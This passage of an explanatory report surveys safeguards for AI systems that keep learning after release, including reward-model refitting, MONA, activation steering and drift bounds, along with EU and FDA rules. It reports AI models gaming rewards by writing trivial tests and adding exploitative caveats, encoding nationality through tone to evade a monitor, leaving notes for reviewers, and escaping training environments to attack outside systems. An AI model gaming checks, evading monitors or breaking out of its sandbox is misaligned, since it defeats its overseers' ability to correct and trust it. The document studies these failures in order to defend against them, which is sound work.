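A continuously learning system also has to enter unfamiliar situations, because it keeps learning in order to handle them. The guarantee doesn't apply if the new policy reaches any state that the trusted policy never visits. If the city changes, the correlation the company measured in January may no longer hold in September, even under the trusted policy. The company could adopt each new version as the trusted one, but then small permitted changes to the dispatcher could add up without limit.

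### Re-fitting the reward model

Developers can also keep the reward up to date. When they train a language model on people's preferences, they usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer, and train the language model to raise the predicted score. As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike those the reward model was fitted to, and some of them get high scores they don't deserve. This is called *overoptimisation*. The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers, fit the reward model again and repeat.

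In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model with 410 million weights. A much larger reward model stood in for the human judges and supplied the true score. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

Repeating reward-model fitting and policy training over several rounds reduced overoptimisation. After one round, a policy that had moved far from its starting point had a negative true score, while policies that had moved just as far after four rounds still scored above zero. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons or averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well, although averaging did better with larger reward models. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every method still showed some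 overoptimisation after the fourth.

The starting point of each round also mattered. Discarding the trained policy and restarting from the original model with the improved reward was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous version often could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting between the old and new versions gave steady improvement but did not fully match restarting from the original model, and some badly overoptimised runs never recovered.

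Restarting from the original version each round is awkward for products that update every few hours, because they normally build on the latest version. Restarting protects against accumulated faults but discards what the policy has learned, so the policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows. A developer might continue from the latest version most of the time and rebuild from the original every few months, but Wolf and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

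Their judge also had fixed preferences. Real users change their minds, so a reward model fitted to every past comparison would reflect opinions that people no longer hold. Collecting more comparisons cannot correct a bias that the judges share, such as a liking for flattery.

### Short-term rewards and approval of plans

Some exploits take several steps, as when a system gives up a little reward now to make a later test easier. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive for such exploits without needing to detect them.

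Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they were thorough. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list, ten lists of one number each can be correct tests, but a program that always returns the first number would pass them all. If correct tests earn 1, and the program then earns another 1 on easy tests but an average of 0.6 on thorough ones,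 ordinary training favours easy tests by 2 to 1.6. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 1, so the later reward does not push the model towards easy ones.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and scored highly on them, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA used the same rewards and produced better programs, although the measured reward was lower. The researchers repeated each run ten times.

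In the second test, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to evade the monitor by describing applicants of some nationalities more negatively, then used that tone to make its decision. The MONA model did not, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. It therefore missed a large part of the available reward, but only the part that the designers did not want it to earn.

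In other tasks, the reward lost by using MONA might be worth having. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would struggle to learn it. Inaccurate approval also lowers performance. In a small grid world, a system with accurate approval could learn the right behaviour while considering only the next step. With very noisy approval, it had to look further ahead to do well, which brought it closer to the point where it would learn to cheat.

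MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single answer, and the programming model could write the expected answers into its program. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the benefit disappeared if approval depended on results. When they based approval on a frozen model's decision about the rewritten loan application, the system learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the text.

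This makes MONA hard to combine with learning from live use. When a programmer accepts an edit after running it, that feedback reflects the edit's result, and Cursor's training relies on such feedback. A company could have experts judge plans before anyone carried them out, but that would be slower and more expensive. The company would also have to avoid choosing between versions by their long-run results, because that could bring back the incentive, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first.

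### Forecasting when hacking will take over

A developer who expects some loopholes to remain can try to predict how soon a model will start exploiting them during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts cheat. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. A high rate of cheating before training did not always lead to an early onset. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the size of the updates also affected when onset occurred.

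Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't imitate the network's weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws some attempts at random, then updates the probabilities for all the problems using effects estimated from real runs. In simplified form,

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β,

where α strengthens or weakens an existing tendency and β adds the influence of what happened on other problems. Suppose the probabilities are 50% correct, 10% hack and 40% other, and the latest attempts give hacking an α of 1.5 and a β of 0.02 while leaving the others unchanged. The hack's share becomes 0.17/1.07, or about 16%. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible onset dates.

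Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict when hacking would take over in eight different set-ups of a model with 4 billion. The median error was 11.3%, so if hacking took over at step 200, a typical forecast would be off by about 23 steps. Forecasts based on five real training runs of the larger model on each set-up had an error of 23.5%, because runs of the same set-up vary a lot. The simulator also ranked the set-ups fairly well by how soon hacking took over, with a correlation of 0.85.

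The researchers designed several orders for the training problems and used the simulator's forecasts to choose the four that looked safest. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The models also produced slightly more correct programs before that point. Hacking tended to set in earlier when training started with easy problems, which is common practice, or when the models made more attempts at each problem.

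A later onset helps when training is supposed to end, because the developer has more time to stop, but a system that never stops learning will eventually reach it. The forecast also requires reference runs on the same set of problems and a program that can recognise the hacks, but customers' requests change from month to month, and the most worrying exploits are the ones nobody has seen yet. Waiting for the threshold of one half would also be far too late for a live service. SimHack is therefore better suited to planning the simulated part of a system's training than to monitoring the system in use.

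### Steering a model's activations

Developers can also intervene while a model is running. A network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can find a direction associated with cheating by taking the average difference between a model's activations when it is about to cheat and its activations when it could cheat but doesn't. *Steering* changes the activations along such a direction without changing the weights.

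Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested this on Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights. They gave it programming tasks with faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. One method, *capping*, leaves the activations alone unless they go too far in the cheating direction. If h is the list of activations, v the direction (with length 1) and τ the limit, the method replaces h with

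h − max(0, v·h − τ) · v.

If v·h, the amount of h in the direction v, is 5 and the limit is 3, this subtracts 2 in that direction. If v·h is 2, h stays the same.

| Method | Cheated on tasks with faulty tests |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% |
| Written principles against cheating, added to the prompt | 2% |
| Capping | 3% or less |
| Always adding a direction found by optimisation | 0% |

The model solved 75% of the original tasks without intervention and 82% with the most effective one, so steering did not make it less capable. Capping did not significantly change its success rate. The same directions also reduced cheating in written tasks unrelated to programming, although the researchers had to choose new limits.

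These are large reductions, but the written principles did almost as well with far fewer resources. The differences between the three remedies are probably too small to rank them. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less effective over long tasks, as the model loses track of them or receives conflicting ones. Written instructions worked well here, where the weights were fixed, but badly in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, where the model was being trained.

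The same difference may affect steering, because the direction comes from one version of the weights and may no longer correspond to cheating after enough updates. If the cap stays on while the company collects training data, only the hacks it fails to stop will earn reward, so training would favour them. Meek and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to evade monitors of this kind, and they kept theirs out of training. They tested only one model. A company could recalculate the direction for each checkpoint, but each time it would need new examples of cheating, including any forms that had emerged since the last one.

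### Which measure suits which failure?

No single measure covers all the failures. A shield can stop the dispatcher from overloading a courier, but it can't correct a slow clock, because that requires an independent record of the time. None of these methods would reliably protect things that the reward leaves out and nobody has thought to restrict. Penalties on a system's overall impact are meant to address that problem, but they need a baseline for measuring impact, which is hard to define after the system has been in use for months.

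| Measure | Failure it addresses | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with an exact detector | Known exploits, such as edited tests or broken tool calls | The detector recognises every form of the exploit, including new ones |
| Action masking | Actions that are always harmful | People can list those actions and update the list when the system gains new ones |
| Shield or prediction filter | Actions that are harmful in some situations | The model of the surroundings stays correct as they change |
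| Staying close in actions | Sudden changes in behaviour, especially in single answers | Small changes in each choice do not add up to a large change in results |
| Staying close in visited states | Exploits that lead to unusual situations | The trusted policy is still acceptable, and the proxy is still reliable where that policy operates |
| Re-fitting the reward model | High scores for answers the reward model has not seen before | New judgements are sound, and training can restart from an unspoiled version |
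| Short-term rewards with approval | Exploits that need several steps | Overseers can judge a plan before seeing its results |
| Forecasting the onset | Known exploits that spread during planned training | The problems and loopholes resemble those in the reference runs |
| Steering activations | Cheating that leaves a recognisable pattern inside the model | The pattern survives each update, and training does not reward hiding it |

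## How can operators and regulators check a system that keeps changing?

A safeguard that works for one checkpoint may fail for the next, so the people responsible for a continuously learning system have to keep checking it as long as it runs. The usual methods of testing, documenting and approving AI systems are designed for products that stay the same after release.

### Why test results expire

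A safety test describes the version of a model that was tested. If the model is frozen, people use that same version, so the result stays valid until the developer releases another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain what happens when a model instead learns from its users. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and has little ability to help anyone exploit a known vulnerability. It then learns from live use for six months.

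If many of its users are security researchers, CodeBot learns attack techniques from legitimate conversations, and the original test underestimates what it can do. Some users also object when it refuses a request, saying they need the code for an authorised security test, and many are telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns to comply when users object, and the original test overestimates how often it refuses. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously, which would make a new test misleading too. These scenarios are invented, but the second is plausible because harmless training data has weakened refusals in experiments.

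Evaluators could test the model continuously, but if the test sessions enter its training data, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many alignment methods share a weakness with tests because both assume a single base model that doesn't change. She suggests one starting point for a solution is the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a connected web, in which revising one belief can require revising others. If neural networks work similarly, evaluators also need to test subjects that the latest update didn't cover.

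Test results can become outdated even when the weights are frozen, because a harmful goal can spread between copies of an agent through shared files or messages after release. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research says in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that this is quite unlikely for current models because they are not reliable or stealthy enough. It compared safety documents from five companies and found that only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed the possibility.

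### Drift bounds, update logs and re-test triggers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several safeguards. A *drift bound* limits how far a deployed system may move from the version that evaluators tested. An *update log* records what the system learned and when, so that investigators can trace a fault. A *re-test trigger* is a condition, such as reaching the drift bound, that requires a new evaluation.

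A drift bound works only if each new version is compared with a fixed one. In the earlier example, a system lost one refusal in 2,000 at each five-hourly update, and comparing each version with the previous one would not reveal the decline. After 41 updates, or about nine days, the refusal rate has fallen from the released version's 99% to below 97%. A bound of two percentage points from the released version stops the updates there. The test must include enough harmful requests to measure such a loss, since with 500, chance alone can shift the result by almost a percentage point.

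Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a system updates every five hours, a test that wrongly fails 5% of sound versions would raise about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days. Staff may then start to ignore real alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a related problem in the company's own training. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

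A drift bound can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. If the dispatcher's couriers switch from bicycles to mopeds, a good policy should change a lot. A harmful change may also be small by the chosen measure. For example, accepting orders at a slightly higher rate can create a long queue.

Some of these measures partly exist. Cursor runs its test suites on each new Composer checkpoint, about every five hours, which amounts to a scheduled re-test trigger. Penalties for moving away from a trusted policy act as a soft drift bound during training. For logs, The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers keep transcripts of agents' actions during training in storage that nobody can later alter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers none of its proposals fully developed. The most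 demanding one, giving regulators a live view of a model's behaviour, is much further from current practice.

The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check a model's internal workings after each update. If researchers knew that 50 internal features produced the model's refusals, they could check those 50 instead of trying thousands of prompts, and might notice the features weakening before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to follow a feature through repeated updates.

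### Testing each release

Operators already have a sequence of checks for new versions, starting with a fixed suite of tests. For the dispatcher, these might consist of recorded orders, simulated storms and attempts to overload a courier. Behdin and colleagues also recommend deliberately disturbing the rewards and sensor readings during development to see how the system adapts.

A test suite can find only the faults that someone has written a test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Developers often add the missing test after an incident. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and the company then added a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits, to see whether a model would go outside them.

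The next step is often an A/B test, which is reliable only if the treatment of one user doesn't affect the others. Suppose a delivery company's dispatch software gets 80% of orders delivered on time. The company assigns half the orders to a new version, which reserves the nearest couriers before the old version can use them. The new version then delivers 90% on time and the old one 70%. The test shows a gain of 20 points, but when the new version handles every order, it can no longer take couriers from the old one, and the rate returns to 80%.

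A *switchback trial*, the method Lyft used, avoids this by alternating the two policies over time. The company might divide the day into two-hour blocks and toss a coin before each one to decide which policy runs the whole city. The two policies never compete for couriers, and the random order keeps either from always getting the lunchtime rush. The estimated effect is the average on-time rate in the new policy's blocks minus that in the old policy's. In this example both averages would be about 80%, so the trial would correctly show no gain.

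Each block still starts with the couriers wherever the previous policy left them. If the effect of those starting positions fades within 30 minutes, the company can discard the first half-hour of each block. With longer blocks, it discards less data but gets fewer comparisons. Two weeks contain 168 two-hour blocks but only 14 one-day blocks, and a few rainy days could easily distort a result based on 14 blocks.

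Switchback trials miss slow harms because both policies serve the same customers. Suppose the new policy's poor service reduces orders from the edge of town from 100 a day to 90 over a month. Those customers are also missing during the old policy's blocks, so the difference between the two policies' averages doesn't show the loss. To detect it, the company would have to keep some districts on the old policy for months. The trials also miss harm to people who don't use the service, because the order log doesn't record it. Even if the company obtained accident reports, serious accidents would probably be too rare to compare between two-hour blocks.

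A trial of a system that keeps learning tests a series of versions. A dispatcher that updates every night goes through 14 versions in a two-week trial. The trial measures the average effect of learning under the conditions of those two weeks, but it doesn't test the version that serves customers afterwards. Behdin and colleagues therefore want evaluation to continue for as long as the system learns, with monitors for performance, changes in the data and violations of safety limits.

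### Fallback and rollback

When a monitor detects a serious fault, the operator needs something else to run. Behdin and colleagues recommend a *fallback policy*, which takes over if the learning system behaves unexpectedly. The operator can also *roll back* the system to an earlier checkpoint.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to leave notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits. It also changed the training environments to prevent a recurrence, since the same faulty rewards would probably have produced the same habits.

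A rollback can't bring back lost customers or repair other damage outside the model. If the faulty version also changed the training data, the next update may start to bring the fault back. Fallback policies can also go out of date because the world changes while they are unused. A policy from January may not account for a bridge that closed in June. Switchback trials help by regularly running the old policy again, which shows whether it still works.

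### Recording what the system is for

A *model card* is a short document about a trained model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations. Its description can become outdated as the model learns. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed a different document for learning systems, the *Reward Report*, which records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, and how both the system and its surroundings change over time. The Center for Human-Compatible AI describes a template with six sections and a change-log. For the dispatcher, it might contain the following:

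| Part of the report | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Assigns orders to couriers in one city and updates every night |
| Optimisation intent | Customers should get food promptly; the on-time score is a proxy for this |
| Institutional interface | Affects customers, couriers, restaurants and other people on the road |
| Implementation | +1 if on time, −1 if late or cancelled; at most three orders per courier |
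| Evaluation | On-time rate, and each district's orders per household compared with before launch |
| System maintenance | Names the people who review the reward and can order a rollback |
| Change-log | May: the dispatcher can now change the delivery area; nobody has reviewed the cancellation penalty |

Someone reading the last entry could have found the loophole, in which the dispatcher stopped cancelling distant orders and refused the addresses instead. A model card that reported the on-time rate would have shown only an improvement.

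The proposal grew out of a distinction between three kinds of feedback. *Control feedback* is a system's immediate reaction to what it observes, as when a thermostat turns on the heating. *Behavioural feedback* is what it learns from the results of its past actions. *Exogenous feedback* comes from outside the system as designed. For instance, editors may start writing clickbait headlines because a news recommender rewards clicks. Designers can seldom predict exogenous feedback, so the report has to record it as it happens.

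The Center's examples are a film recommender called MovieLens, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and a hypothetical policy for merging self-driving cars into traffic. These are the proposal's own illustrations of the format, so they aren't evidence that Reward Reports prevent harm. A Reward Report also depends on someone noticing a change and being willing to write it down.

### The EU rules

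The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products listed in Annex I, such as lifts. A code editor's suggestion system would not normally qualify, but the dispatcher might, because Annex III covers systems that allocate work according to people's individual behaviour, for example by giving the best orders to the fastest couriers.

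*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. For systems that keep learning after release, its fourth paragraph requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. The rule seems meant for cases like a dispatcher that serves the edge of town badly and then retrains on orders from the customers who stayed. But a system could exploit its reward without such a loop, and then only the general duties would apply.

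The article leaves a lot open, including what level of robustness is "appropriate". The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways to measure robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A system that learns every night might then need a new assessment every day, so the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that the first assessment must have covered those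 changes.

The dispatcher's maker could declare that nightly updates will change how the system matches orders with couriers, while the limit of three orders per courier stays fixed. These updates would not require a new assessment, but letting the dispatcher set the delivery area would probably require one. A provider can describe a range of settings in advance more easily than an exploit it hasn't thought of. An unforeseen exploit would fall outside the exception, but the provider would first have to notice it. For most Annex III uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider needs to approve the plan.

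The Act therefore relies heavily on monitoring after release. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this monitoring as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. It is difficult to decide when a change counts as a substantial modification, so *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through separate cases for a hiring system and a medical device.

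There is no record yet of how these rules work in practice. The Digital Omnibus, identified in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, that article now comes into force on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Conformity assessments check systems against requirements like these, so the exception for planned changes will have little practical effect before those dates.

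### Planned changes to medical devices

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, a federal law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must stay within its intended use.

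Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its manufacturer could plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of scans. The plan wouldn't let the manufacturer extend the program to detecting brain tumours, because that is a different use.

The FDA accepted such plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020, it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. A regulator and a manufacturer can therefore agree on changes to a real product in advance, but this case isn't evidence that a plan has stopped a harmful update, or that the method would suit a device that updates itself between inspections. A stroke program is also easier to check than the dispatcher, because doctors can eventually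 establish whether a patient had a stroke, which gives the manufacturer an independent standard for its tests.

### What AI laboratories changed in 2026

The large AI laboratories mostly release frozen models, so their checks during training resemble those a continuously learning system would need after deployment. Several laboratories tightened these checks after their models broke into outside systems.

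Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a program to detect attempts to escape a training environment, and designed it to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand or the company had improved the detector.

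An earlier change dealt more directly with faulty rewards. By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each one had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. Re-testing the source of the reward in this way may catch an exploitable rule before a model learns to use it. Anthropic acknowledges that some faulty environments still get through.

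OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, maintains the position the company took after the September incident, that frontier models should train without live internet access. OpenAI isolates its training systems in several layers and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

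Speed matters when a system changes while it is being checked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of July's attack on Hugging Face through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after it knew about the attack, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

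OpenAI can now stop a research system's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. Anthropic has since also restricted internet access in its internal evaluations, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported in October.

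These accounts come from the companies themselves. Operators of a product that learns from live use could adopt the separate stop control and the reward reviews, but they couldn't isolate the product from the outside world without cutting off the feedback it learns from.

### Should deployed models stay frozen?

The case for freezing a policy is that developers can test it thoroughly, catalogue its failures and establish its limits before release. No one can test a large language model on every possible request, but evidence about a frozen model accumulates. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if a failure hasn't occurred in n independent trials, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If a dispatcher handles 100 orders in a day without a certain failure, the rate of that failure is below 3%. If the same policy handles 36,500 orders over a year without that failure, the rate is below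 about 1 in 12,000. If the policy changes every night, the year's record provides only one day's evidence for each of 365 policies, unless the company can show that the updates don't affect that failure.

Freezing a system also makes faults easier to trace, because investigators can rerun the same version and reproduce what it did. If a system that keeps learning causes harm, they first have to recover the version that was running at the time, then work out whether the fault came from the original training or from something it learned in use.

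Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't a safer alternative, because the world changes around it. If so, the dispatcher's year of evidence is a poor guide to how it will perform next year, when there may be new roads, couriers and customers. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement becomes less accurate as its joints wear. A fixed policy then either degrades, perhaps dangerously, or needs people to intervene, which carries its own risks. A system that can learn might also adapt to new safety rules without its developer training a replacement from scratch.

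Behdin and colleagues also cite the large body of research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety. This is less convincing, because methods for making learning safer don't show that live learning is safer than retraining a model separately and testing it before release. They accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but object that people usually decide when to retrain and what to change, which limits the system to what those people know. However, that human decision is useful to an inspector because it creates a point at which somebody can test the new version and refuse to release it.

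The disagreement is therefore partly about how long a version should stay fixed. Even Cursor Tab, one of Behdin and colleagues' main examples, keeps each checkpoint fixed until the next release. A shorter interval is better when conditions change quickly and the resulting mistakes show up in the reward, as they do when Lyft runs short of drivers in one area. A longer interval is better when harm takes months to appear or never affects the reward, because more learning won't correct it and a stable version makes it easier to find.

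An operator can also use different intervals for different parts of a system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating the components that learn from those that keep the system safe. The dispatcher could update its travel time estimates every night, while its reward, permitted actions and limit on orders per courier stayed fixed until people had tested a change. The estimates could still go wrong, but the company could check them against actual journey times.
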